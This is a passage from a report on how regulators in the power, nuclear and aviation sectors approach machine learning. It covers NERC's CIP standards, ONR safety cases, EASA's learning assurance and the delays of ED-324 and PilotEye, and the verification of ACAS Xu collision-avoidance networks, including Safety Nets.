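| NERC's standards for data centres | With the federal regulator since November 2026 | Not yet, and they concern data centres as users of power |

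The Department of Homeland Security's framework divides responsibilities among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure owners, civil society and governments. Its recommendations for owners include keeping people involved in important decisions and monitoring how AI systems perform. The framework was voluntary even before President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

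CISA's principles are more useful to an engineer. Under them, a utility should understand AI's risks, decide whether it needs AI at all, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Much of the advice is specific. For instance, a plant should send data out to an AI system instead of giving that system a permanent connection into the control network, because an attacker could use the connection. But the agencies write that all actions under the document are voluntary. They also acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for industrial plant. A utility that follows the advice closely could still lack an accepted way to show that its model is safe.

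NIST, the US standards institute, is adapting its general AI risk framework to infrastructure. The concept note *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes a profile for control systems as well as office computers. According to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the profile will cover energy, water and transport and set out practices for operators to consider.

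Voluntary guidance matters most in the water sector, which has no equivalent of NERC. A day after CISA published its principles, WaterISAC, an information-sharing body for water companies, passed them on to the sector in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025). Even ordinary cybersecurity has been difficult to make compulsory. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include it in their inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction within months after several states and water associations sued. The EU, however, classifies AI safety components in water, gas and electricity supply as high-risk, under rules that a later section covers.

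### What NERC's binding standards cover

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can enforce them with fines. The standards had been voluntary since the 1960s, but after the 2003 blackout Congress made them mandatory through the Energy Policy Act of 2005, according to a timeline in ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up 2025 Workshop Presentations* (2025).

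Several of these standards already set mandatory rules for the conventional backup. One requires companies to disconnect customers automatically when grid frequency falls, and another sets how often they must maintain and test their relays. Utilities can therefore choose a forecasting model freely but have much less freedom over the protection behind it. This division is sensible as long as the model remains advisory and the backup works independently of it.

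NERC's cybersecurity standards (CIP) apply to the computers that monitor and control the grid. According to a February 2026 commentary on Energy Central, almost all of them predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it. One of them, CIP-010, requires utilities to record a baseline for important systems, including the installed software, open network ports and security patches, and to authorise changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, notes that a supplier can update a model and alter the advice on an operator's screen without changing anything in the baseline, so the utility's change process may never detect the update. Makers of generative medical devices have the same problem when another company supplies their language model.

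NERC has been reviewing whether the CIP standards keep up with new risks, including AI. Its vice president Soo Jin Kim told the American Public Power Association that the environment is "evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development". Yet the changes to standards presented for NERC in *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) cover matters such as stronger log-ins, encryption and cloud services, and none is specific to AI. In an industry survey for the review, attacks on AI tools ranked 18th of 21 risks, and regulatory lag 20th. The ranking is weak evidence, since the scores were close together and 43 of the 88 responses indicated fatigue with the number of risks. The survey was also about security, and its list of risks did not include a model making errors without being attacked.

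NERC has moved faster on data centres as users of electricity. In July 2024 a fault on a Virginia power line led data centres using about 1,500 MW to switch to their own backup power almost at once, leaving the grid with a sudden surplus. NERC's response included a task force that October and a formal alert in September 2025, according to Lauby's *NERC Large Load Actions* (2026). NERC issued a voluntary guideline in May 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) explains. FERC ordered binding standards two months later, according to Patel's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026).

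The proposed standards would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), 28 months after the incident. The grid's regulators can evidently turn guidance into binding rules within a few years once a disturbance has exposed a specific problem. No incident involving learned components in control rooms is yet as well known as the one in Virginia.

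### Nuclear plants have to justify what they install

A British nuclear operator needs a site licence, and the licence requires a safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges that case against its safety assessment principles, which mostly state what a plant must achieve and leave the operator to show how. The operator already has to justify any learned component that could affect safety, so no rule needs to mention machine learning.

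*The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which consultants wrote for ONR, tested whether this approach suits machine learning. The consultants found the principles strong but concluded that the guidance beneath them needed interpretation and additional reasoning. They mostly assumed that a model would stop learning before deployment, since one that keeps learning could become unsafe later. They advised ONR to develop a framework for AI, work on system architecture and data, engage with standards bodies and help the industry build expertise.

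The difficulty is clearest in ONR's "two-legged" approach to computer-based safety systems. The first leg, production excellence, requires evidence of high-quality work from the specification to final commissioning. For the second, independent confidence-building, people outside the development team examine and test the finished product. A learned component weakens both legs because it has neither a full written specification nor code that an outsider can trace. Outsiders can still test it, but a dangerous error may lie between two test cases, as the 2021 study illustrates.

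ONR has since tried out proposed AI applications in a regulatory sandbox with the Environment Agency. In September 2024, ONR also published a paper of joint principles with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. The three regulators want developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts, and to design the surrounding system to tolerate the AI's errors. They expect existing nuclear engineering principles to apply, but recognise that nuclear standards specific to AI are lacking. The paper is advice and does not change the law in any of the three countries.

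The NRC has more detailed rules and guides than ONR. Its 2023 AI strategy grades uses of AI from those that only give people insight to fully autonomous operation. A contractor then searched the NRC's regulatory guides for places where AI might not fit and found dozens of possible gaps, some in guides that assume a person will perform a task. US plants can make some changes without asking the NRC first, but only if they evaluate each one against set criteria and it passes. A neural network that could shut down a reactor would raise nearly all the difficulties that these rules pose for AI, while a document search tool raises few.

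### Whether goals adapt faster than detailed rules

The nuclear industry has had a similar experience with ordinary software. Sizewell B, a British reactor that started up in 1995, has a computer-based protection system. Its designers originally aimed for no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. When assessors doubted that anyone could demonstrate this, a review of the wider safety case found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor had a separate shutdown system that did not use computers. By the 3/p rule, the new target reduced the number of failure-free tests needed from 30,000 to 3,000. The operator could change its safety argument without waiting for a change in regulation. In the US, the NRC first approved a fully digital protection system for an operating plant in 2010, at Oconee in South Carolina.

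The comparison only modestly favours goal-based licensing. Sizewell B was a new plant, while Oconee had to replace old equipment, and American companies were building few reactors in those years. British approval was not quick or easy either, because assessors demanded extensive independent analysis of the code, which is difficult to do for a neural network. Goal-based licensing avoids the delay of rewriting rules, but it does not supply missing evidence. Three years after the 2021 study, the regulators still lacked AI standards for nuclear plants.

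Goal-based rules cover unforeseen changes better than prescriptive ones. A British licensee must control any modification that could affect safety, so a supplier's model update would count even if no list of baseline items mentioned it. The licensee would still have to learn of the update, which depends on its contract with the supplier.

A goal-based system also needs regulators with the time and expertise to judge each safety case. The US has fewer than 100 operating power reactors but about 50,000 community water systems, many with only a few staff. No agency could review a safety case from every water system. A short binding rule that the conventional shutdown must work without the model would be much easier for a small waterworks to follow and for an inspector to check.

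## Aviation, where approval waits for accepted evidence

An aircraft maker, like a nuclear operator, has to justify its software before anyone relies on it. It usually does so by following DO-178C, a standard from the American body RTCA that American and European regulators accept. Industry and regulators have been working on an equivalent for learned components since 2019. Until they finish, each applicant has to negotiate with the regulator over what evidence is sufficient.

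### Why a network defeats the usual checks

DO-178C grades software from A to E by the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, level C for software whose failure would, for example, significantly increase the crew's workload, and level E for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. As with software under IEC 61508, the level determines how strict the development must be but doesn't set a failure rate.

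The standard relies heavily on traceability. Suppose a system must warn the pilots if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers break that requirement into more detailed ones, a programmer writes code for each, and a reviewer traces the requirements to the code and the code back to the requirements. A line of code that traces to no requirement is a problem even if it works. Testers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. At level C, every statement must run at least once. At level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision, such as the height or the position of the wheels, can change the outcome by itself.

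The code that runs a neural network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, which a reviewer can trace easily. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no requirement explains why one of several million weights is 0.18 and not 0.81. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a tester could reach 100 per cent coverage with a single photograph.

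### EASA's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first classifies an AI system by how much it does without a person. EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels, and the right-hand column shows what each would mean for a system that finds runways in camera images.

| Level | Role of the AI | A runway detector at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts recorded landing videos by type of runway |
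| 1 | Assists a person | Shows the pilot where the runway is |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | Steers the approach while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Lands an aircraft with nobody on board |

These numbers describe how independently a system acts, while DO-178C's letters describe how much harm its failure could cause. A Level 1 detector could still be very dangerous if pilots relied on it to descend through fog. For now, EASA accepts learned components only at design level C or below, and only if developers train them on labelled examples and freeze them before use. A maker can't claim a lower design level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

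EASA asks for learning assurance in place of the missing trace from requirement to code. Learning assurance is evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the data and training, so that the component meets its requirements and works on inputs that were not in its training data. EASA developed the idea in a 2020 report with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up that wanted to certify neural networks for aircraft. The partnership gave the agency a real system to study, but the company had an interest in the result. EASA acknowledged that the report was based on one use case and set out to generalise it.

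### The W-shaped process, with a runway detector

Engineers often draw development as a V, with the steps from requirements to code going down the left side and tests of larger and larger parts going up the right. EASA's process is a W because it has two dips, with training at the bottom of the first and installation on the aircraft's computer at the bottom of the second. The example here is a Level 1 runway detector, similar to the visual landing guidance that EASA uses as a test case. The numbers are illustrative.

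The team first sets the requirements. It defines the operational domain as daylight, good visibility, paved runways and distances of 1 to 4 km. Within that domain, the detector must outline the runway correctly in at least 97 per cent of images.

The next stage is data management, which fills much of the role that detailed requirements have in DO-178C. The team films approaches, marks the runway in each image and has other people check the marks. It then looks for gaps, such as too few images of wet runways or low sun. EASA wants evidence that the data are accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the whole operational domain. The team divides the images into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set that it holds back until the end. It should divide them by airport, because otherwise nearly identical frames from one approach could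 end up in both the training and test sets and make the detector look better than it is.

In the third stage, learning process management, the team chooses the network's design, the training software and the measures of success. It then trains the model and freezes it. Learning process verification, at the middle peak of the W, then requires the frozen model to perform well on the test airports.

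The second dip covers moving the model from the powerful laboratory computers used for training to the aircraft's computer, which is slower and may store each weight less precisely. Engineers convert the model, then repeat the tests on the real hardware to show that the conversion has not made it worse. Once the converted model works with the camera and the cockpit display, reviewers independently go back over the data and the training. Finally, the team tests the detector against its original requirements. If the team later changes the hardware, it has to work out which of these steps to repeat.

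### What the evidence has to show

The hardest thing to show is that the detector will generalise, meaning that it will work on runways it has never seen. In a document quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA called this the main challenge. The agency asks for a numerical bound on how much worse the model could perform in use than in tests.

Suppose the detector gets 1 per cent of 10,000 test images wrong. If the images are independent, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how much higher the true error rate could be. With 95 per cent confidence, for n images, the gap is at most

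√(ln 20 ÷ 2n)

which comes to about 1.2 percentage points. The true error rate is then no more than 2.2 per cent, and the detector meets its requirement. But if the 10,000 images came from only 100 approaches, the team has something closer to 100 independent trials. The gap grows to 12 points, and the true error rate could be as high as 13 per cent. To bring the gap down to 2 points, the team would have to film about 3,750 approaches. Sharper methods need fewer, but all of them cover only approaches like the ones in the test. Bounds that mathematicians derive from the complexity of a network are usually too loose to guarantee anything useful when it has millions of weights.

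Evidence of robustness covers small disturbances, such as glare or dirt on the lens, and abnormal conditions, such as a failing camera. EASA also wants two kinds of explanation. Engineers need to be able to investigate errors, for example with a heatmap of the parts of an image that most affected the result. Pilots need something simpler and quicker, such as a warning that the detector's confidence is low. A heatmap can reveal that a network has relied on the wrong thing, like the snow in the bears example, but a sensible heatmap doesn't prove that the next answer will be right. Where nobody can fully explain a model, EASA expects additional safeguards.

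The maker has to show that a pilot overseeing the system can realistically notice an error and recover from it. EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. An aircraft approaching at 60 metres per second covers the last kilometre in about 17 seconds, so a pilot who notices then that the outline is wrong has very little time to recover.

A developer who knows all these objectives may still not know how to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods to use. EASA's two-year research project, MLEAP, looked for concrete tools and methods, but a team that calculates a bound for its runway detector still can't be sure the agency will accept the calculation.

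### The European rules so far

| Date | Document | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | First joint report with Daedalean | The W-shaped process |
| 2021 | Second joint report with Daedalean | Further work that EASA used in its first guidance |
| December 2021 | Concept paper, first issue | Guidance for Level 1 |
| March 2024 | Concept paper, second issue | Guidance for Level 2 |
| November 2025 | NPA 2025-07 | Proposed general requirements for trustworthy AI |
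| June 2026 | Concept paper, proposed third issue | Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| Still to come in September 2026 | Second proposal | Requirements for individual parts of aviation |

None of these documents is binding. NPA 2025-07 is a notice of proposed amendment, EASA's usual first step towards a binding rule. It also responds to the EU AI Act, which a later section covers. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. The second proposal will connect the general requirements to existing aviation rules. The trade publication AIN reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

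The schedule has slipped slightly. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) forecast the Level 3 guidance by the end of 2025 and the end of the rulemaking in late 2027. EASA (2026) released that guidance in June as a draft for comment.

EASA can approve a product before it finishes its rules, by writing special conditions that apply the concept paper to a single project. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. But when EASA described its AI work to a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, it listed guidance, research and proposed rules, and no approved product.

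### An industry standard that is still a draft

Regulators would prefer to rely on an industry standard, as they do with DO-178C. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, gives June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned a second for March 2026. The June target has passed, and the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists the standard as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. A companion document with worked examples, which developers may need nearly as much as the standard itself, has slipped by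 a year to mid-2027.

The first edition of ED-324 will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, and only up to level C. It leaves out information security and human factors. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. Some of the delay is normal for an international committee, but this disagreement suggests that the experts also lack methods they trust. A detector used to land an airliner in fog would probably fall under level A or B, so this edition would not help its maker even if it were published now.

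EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has a different objection, which comes from how the agency works.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA starts with individual products. When a design raises questions that existing rules don't cover, the agency and the applicant agree on an issue paper, which records what evidence the agency will accept. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI keeps existing methods wherever they work and recommends starting with low-risk uses. It also limits the first approvals to "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, and leaves "learning" AI, which keeps changing, for later.

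Collins Aerospace took this route with a tool that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces a much heavier conventional calculation, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, so the tool needs only level D. Collins described the network, the conditions it was meant for, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how such evidence could satisfy the rules, but this did not give permission to install the tool. The case was easy because engineers can compare the network's answers with those of the calculation it replaces, whereas they can check a runway detector only against outlines that people drew.

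The FAA objects that ED-324 concentrates on the development process. The agency wants evidence about the finished model, including its expected error, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and what it does outside its operational domain. This is reasonable, since a team can document its training perfectly and still produce a bad model. But tests of the finished model have the limits described at the start of the report, and they mean little unless someone has checked the test data, so a regulator needs evidence about both the process and the model.

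The FAA's research suggests that existing methods will not be enough for AI. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. The work ended in September 2024, and the report came out 21 months later, in June 2026.

The report also examines run-time assurance, in which a simpler monitor watches the learned component and switches to a safe fallback if the component goes outside set limits. A monitor for the runway detector could use satellite navigation to compare each outline with the runway's surveyed position and reject any more than 30 metres off. Engineers could certify this monitor under DO-178C. But it would fail if someone jammed the satellite signal, which is one of the times a pilot would most want the detector.

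### PilotEye's moving date

PilotEye uses a camera and a neural network to warn pilots of small aircraft about other traffic, including gliders and drones that don't broadcast their position. Daedalean developed it with Avidyne, a US avionics maker. According to Daedalean, the FAA wrote an issue paper in April 2022 and EASA wrote its equivalent. The two agencies have assessed the system side by side.

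That July, AIN's *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics* (2022) reported that Avidyne expected PilotEye to be certified in 2023. The company still had that target in May 2023, according to Hughes's *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* (2023). The date then moved to early 2025, according to Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*. By June 2025 it was the end of that year, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025), an article promoting Daedalean. PilotEye had by then passed two of its four audits. That autumn, *Daedalean PilotEye*, by the pilots' association AOPA, reported that it had still passed only two and that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation.

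In January 2026 the drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for about $225 million, Aerospace Testing International reported. Daedalean's chief executive moved to Destinus's military programmes. Destinus said the civil work would continue, but neither company appears to have announced a certificate since.

The missed dates are weak evidence that regulators caused the delay. Companies tend to give customers and investors optimistic dates, and Avidyne's conventional navigation software was also behind schedule in 2022, partly because of parts shortages. But a company with ordinary software knows which evidence it must produce, whereas Daedalean had to help invent the method while using it, with two regulators checking.

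The wait may also have contributed to the move towards defence. In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), Gouverneur, the chief executive, called uncrewed and uncertified military markets excellent proving grounds. These markets also bring in revenue without a civil certificate. Nobody outside the company can say how much that influenced the sale.

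### What waiting costs

EASA says some AI applications have a demonstrable safety benefit. AIN's promotional article describes systems that would warn pilots of power lines, which are very hard to see from the air, and of vehicles or animals on runways without a control tower. These claims come from the seller, but the dangers are real and mostly affect small aircraft. US general aviation, which includes most private flying, has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, a far higher rate than the airlines'.

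For a system that only gives warnings, the risk of early approval may be fairly small. Suppose a pilot alone spots 60 of every 100 aircraft on a conflicting course in time, and a detector catches 80. If their misses are independent, both miss only 8. The pilot may come to trust the detector and look outside less. Even if the pilot then spots only 30, the two together miss

0.70 × 0.20 × 100 = 14

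which is still far fewer than the 40 that the pilot missed before. The detector would have to catch fewer than 43 in 100 to leave the pilot worse off. The real margin is narrower, because haze hides aircraft from both the eye and the camera, and false alarms distract. A regulator would therefore still need good evidence that the catch rate holds up in poor conditions, but it would not need to know the rate very precisely.

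The same reasoning does not apply to a system that a pilot can't check. If a detector guides a landing in fog, its errors can send the aircraft off course, and every aircraft with the same software has the same weaknesses. The Boeing 737 MAX showed how much harm a shared fault can do, although its software did not use machine learning. A flight-control function that relied on a single sensor contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the malfunction and respond within seconds. Regulators grounded the fleet worldwide, and the US grounding lasted 20 months.

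A delay of several years is therefore hard to justify for traffic warnings in small aircraft, if regulators require makers to report missed aircraft and false alarms once the system is in use. It is much easier to justify for automatic landing in airliners, because conventional systems can already do this at suitably equipped airports. The makers' most practical complaint is about having to do the approval work twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, warn that separate European and American approvals could make learned components too expensive to field. The agencies could reduce that cost by accepting each other's findings, and they could start before ED-324 is ready.

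## An aircraft collision-avoidance network that can be checked against its specification

Collins Aerospace's altitude tool was an easy case because engineers could compare the network with the calculation it replaced. They can make the same kind of comparison for ACAS Xu, which keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft and so makes much more dangerous decisions. The version that standards bodies published in 2020 looks up each decision in a table, and researchers have spent about a decade trying to replace the table with small neural networks. The table gives the intended answer for every situation it covers, so anyone with the table can check a network against it one situation at a time.

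### Seven inputs, five advisories and a very large table

Once a second, the system takes in seven facts about the drone and a nearby aircraft, the intruder:

- the distance between them
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until they are no longer safely separated in height
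- the previous advisory

The horizontal part of the system, the subject of most of the research, then issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four call for a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second), to the left or right. Even a strong turn takes 30 seconds to change the drone's heading by 90 degrees, so the system has to act early.

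To build the table, designers modelled an encounter as a series of steps, with probabilities for how the aircraft might move and penalties for collisions and needless alerts. A computer then calculated the expected penalty for each advisory in each state, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest. Distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so the table covers only a grid of chosen values, and the system uses the grid point nearest to what the sensors measure.

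The full table of scores filled hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a thinned-out version of just over 2 GB. This was still too large for certified aircraft computers, many of which are old designs, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. The researchers trained a 2.4 MB network to reproduce the table's scores. Its choice of advisory differed from the table's at about 2 per cent of grid points. But it took 50 times as long to run, so they replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation.

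In 10 million simulated encounters, near mid-air collisions were about as common with the final networks (145 per million) as with the table (147 per million). This suggests that compressing the table had little effect on safety.

### What an average accuracy hides

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables point by point. They counted states where the table gives "clear of conflict" separately from those where it gives a turn.

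| Network | Agreement where the table has "clear of conflict" | Agreement where the table has a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 57% |
| 2 | 97% | 70% |
| 3 | 92% | 69% |
| 4 | 99% | 60% |
| 5 | 98% | 60% |

The networks do worst where a mistake is most dangerous. States that need no turn form large, uniform regions that a network can learn easily, but states that need a turn lie in narrow regions with complicated borders, where a small change in angle can change the correct advice from a weak left to a strong right.

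An average would barely show this. As an illustration, suppose that 95,000 of 100,000 states are clear and the other 5,000 need a turn, and that a network matches the table on 98 per cent of the clear states and 60 per cent of the rest. It then matches on

95,000 × 0.98 + 5,000 × 0.60 = 96,100

states, or 96.1 per cent. A box with no inputs that always answered "clear of conflict" would score 95 per cent. The network is far more useful than that box, but its headline figure is only about one point higher, and it gets 2,000 of the 5,000 dangerous states wrong. A buyer who wants to know whether the drone will turn when it should needs the 60 per cent figure.

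The test probably makes the compression look worse than it was. A mismatch can be as mild as a weak left in place of a strong left, and Boniol and colleagues do not report how often a network failed to order any turn. The tables also seem to have changed since Julian and colleagues trained their networks. The earlier grid had 120 million points in all, while the five tables in the 2026 test have nearly 90 million each. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing old networks with newer tables. Julian and colleagues reported that their single large network kept 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turns.

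The network could also have many mismatches despite its good simulation results. The system issues a new advisory every second, so it can often correct a poor one before it matters, and random encounters seldom reach the rarest states. But neither fact helps much if the network is wrong for several seconds in a row during an encounter.

### Proving a rule for every input

Checking grid points also leaves the inputs between them untested, and a network can behave unexpectedly there. Formal verification covers those inputs with a mathematical proof. An engineer writes a rule, such as "if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the output is never clear of conflict", and a program searches for an input that breaks it. If the program proves that none exists, the rule holds for every input in the stated range.

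The nodes make the networks hard to check. Each of the 45 networks has 300 nodes, and each node adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive (on) or zero otherwise (off). If an engineer knew which nodes were on, the network would reduce to a linear formula that a standard algorithm could check quickly. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off.

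*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that avoids trying most of them. It lets some nodes temporarily break the on-or-off rule while it looks for a solution, then repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repairs keep failing. The researchers used it to prove the rule about an intruder straight ahead for 42 networks in about eight hours. Another rule took four and a half days on 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four more. For one rule it found a counterexample, an input on which a network disagreed with the table.

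Newer tools mostly calculate bounds on what a network can output. The following example adapts one from Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and a small network computes

y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂

The rule is that z must never exceed 3. Since y₁ and y₂ can each reach 2, a quick calculation gives z an upper limit of 4, which doesn't prove the rule. This limit is too high because y₁ and y₂ cannot both be 2. The tool can split the problem into one case where x₂ is positive and one where it is negative. In each case, one of the two sums can reach 2 and the other only 1, so z is at most 3 and the rule holds. Better methods track how y₁ and y₂ depend on each other and need no split here. On large networks they have to split too, and every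 split can double the number of cases.

Verification tools have quickly become faster at checking the ACAS Xu networks, now a standard test with 186 combinations of network and rule. Some combinations originally took days. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this year's contestants had 116 seconds for each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists many that tools solved in a few seconds.

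Larger networks are still hard to check because, in the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of nodes, and the calculations must fit in a graphics card's memory. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of 60,000 checks on image classifiers that developers had trained specifically to make proofs easier. The images were at most 64 pixels square, yet the best tool failed to finish 5 per cent of the checks within 1,000 seconds each. The tools can also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required counterexample, although the winner did so only once.

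### What a proved rule leaves open

Whether the aircraft miss each other depends on a whole sequence of advisories and on how the drone responds, so a proof about one advisory does not show that they will. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the sequence, assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from every possible near-collision, one second at a time, to see whether an ordinary encounter could lead there.

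The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. In the most worrying case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back. Random simulation is a poor way to find near-collisions. With both aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 on average. When the height difference was changing, most batches of that size contained none.

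Compression probably did not cause all of these failures. In one case the drone was slow, the intruder was fast, and the system took no action until they were about 60,000 feet apart, a range set by its designers, which was too late. A network that copied the table perfectly could have the same flaw. In the terms used at the start of the report, checking that the network matches the table is verification, and showing that the table prevents collisions is validation.

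Bak and Tran also proved safety in a limited case. They rounded the positions, headings and speeds before passing them to the networks, which made the networks behave like a large finite table. Under the same ideal assumptions, this version avoids every near-collision if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, a speed few drones reach. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) studied a related system that tells aircraft to climb or descend. They proved it safe over unlimited time in some scenarios and mapped the unsafe regions in others.

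### Safety Nets

If a network is mostly right and the table shows where it is wrong, engineers can simply store the corrections. This is the idea of a Safety Net, which Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built and tested. It takes four steps:

1. Train a network on the whole table.
2. Run the network on every grid point and compare its advisory with the table's.
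3. Store every grid point where they disagree, along with the table's advisory.
4. In flight, round the measured state to the nearest grid point and look there in the store first. Use the network only if the store has no entry.

Every state the system can look up is already in the table, so the network can be trained and tested on the same data, which is usually a serious mistake. Memorising the data does no harm here because there are no new cases. A bad network is as safe as a good one because the store corrects all its errors, but the store then takes up more memory.

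Christensen and colleagues tried this on two simplified open-source systems, one for turns (HCAS) and one for climbs and descents (VCAS).

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and store together | 5 MB | 234 MB |

An average HCAS network therefore needs only about 190 corrections, while a VCAS network needs about 90,000, and the store makes up more than 99 per cent of the VCAS system's total size. Both systems would fit in a modern flight computer with 512 MB of memory, and on a desktop processor both produce an advisory in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. With the store in place, the advisory matches the table at every grid point, so performance on the grid is no worse in use than in tests. Christensen and colleagues argue that this match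 directly satisfies several of EASA's objectives, including the one that requires a bound on how much performance could drop between tests and use.

The savings are less impressive than they look. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a table of at least 4 GB, which makes HCAS nearly 900 times smaller and VCAS about 18 times smaller. But that table belongs to the full system, and the simplified ones cover far fewer states. HCAS, for instance, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Since these Safety Nets store only the final advisory and no scores, the fair comparison is with a plain list of advisories for the same grid, at one byte each:

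HCAS: 40 × 53,792 ≈ 2.2 million bytes, or 2.2 MB

VCAS: 9 × 4,053,465 ≈ 36.5 million bytes, or 36.5 MB

Both lists are smaller than the Safety Nets that are meant to compress them. The researchers estimate that a more compact file format could shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 21 MB. However, packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the plain list to about 18 MB. The experiment shows that the method gives exact agreement, but not yet that it saves memory. Showing that would take a test on the full system, where Christensen and colleagues expect a Safety Net to be considerably larger than the ones they built.

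The guarantee also covers only the grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's direction, spaced 9 degrees apart on average, and the system treats any direction in between as the nearest value. An earlier version of the method, from 2021, proved agreement across the continuous space between grid points, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to loss of vertical separation.

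### Compressing the tables without a network

Boniol and colleagues turn each table into a binary decision diagram instead of a network. The diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that stores repeated parts only once. Suppose a drone should turn if an intruder is close and is also either ahead or closing in. A complete tree of answers to those three questions has eight endings. In a diagram, the first question can be whether the intruder is close. If it isn't, the drone doesn't need to turn, whatever the other answers are. If it is, the next question is whether the intruder is ahead. The diagram needs the question of whether it is closing in only if it is not ahead.

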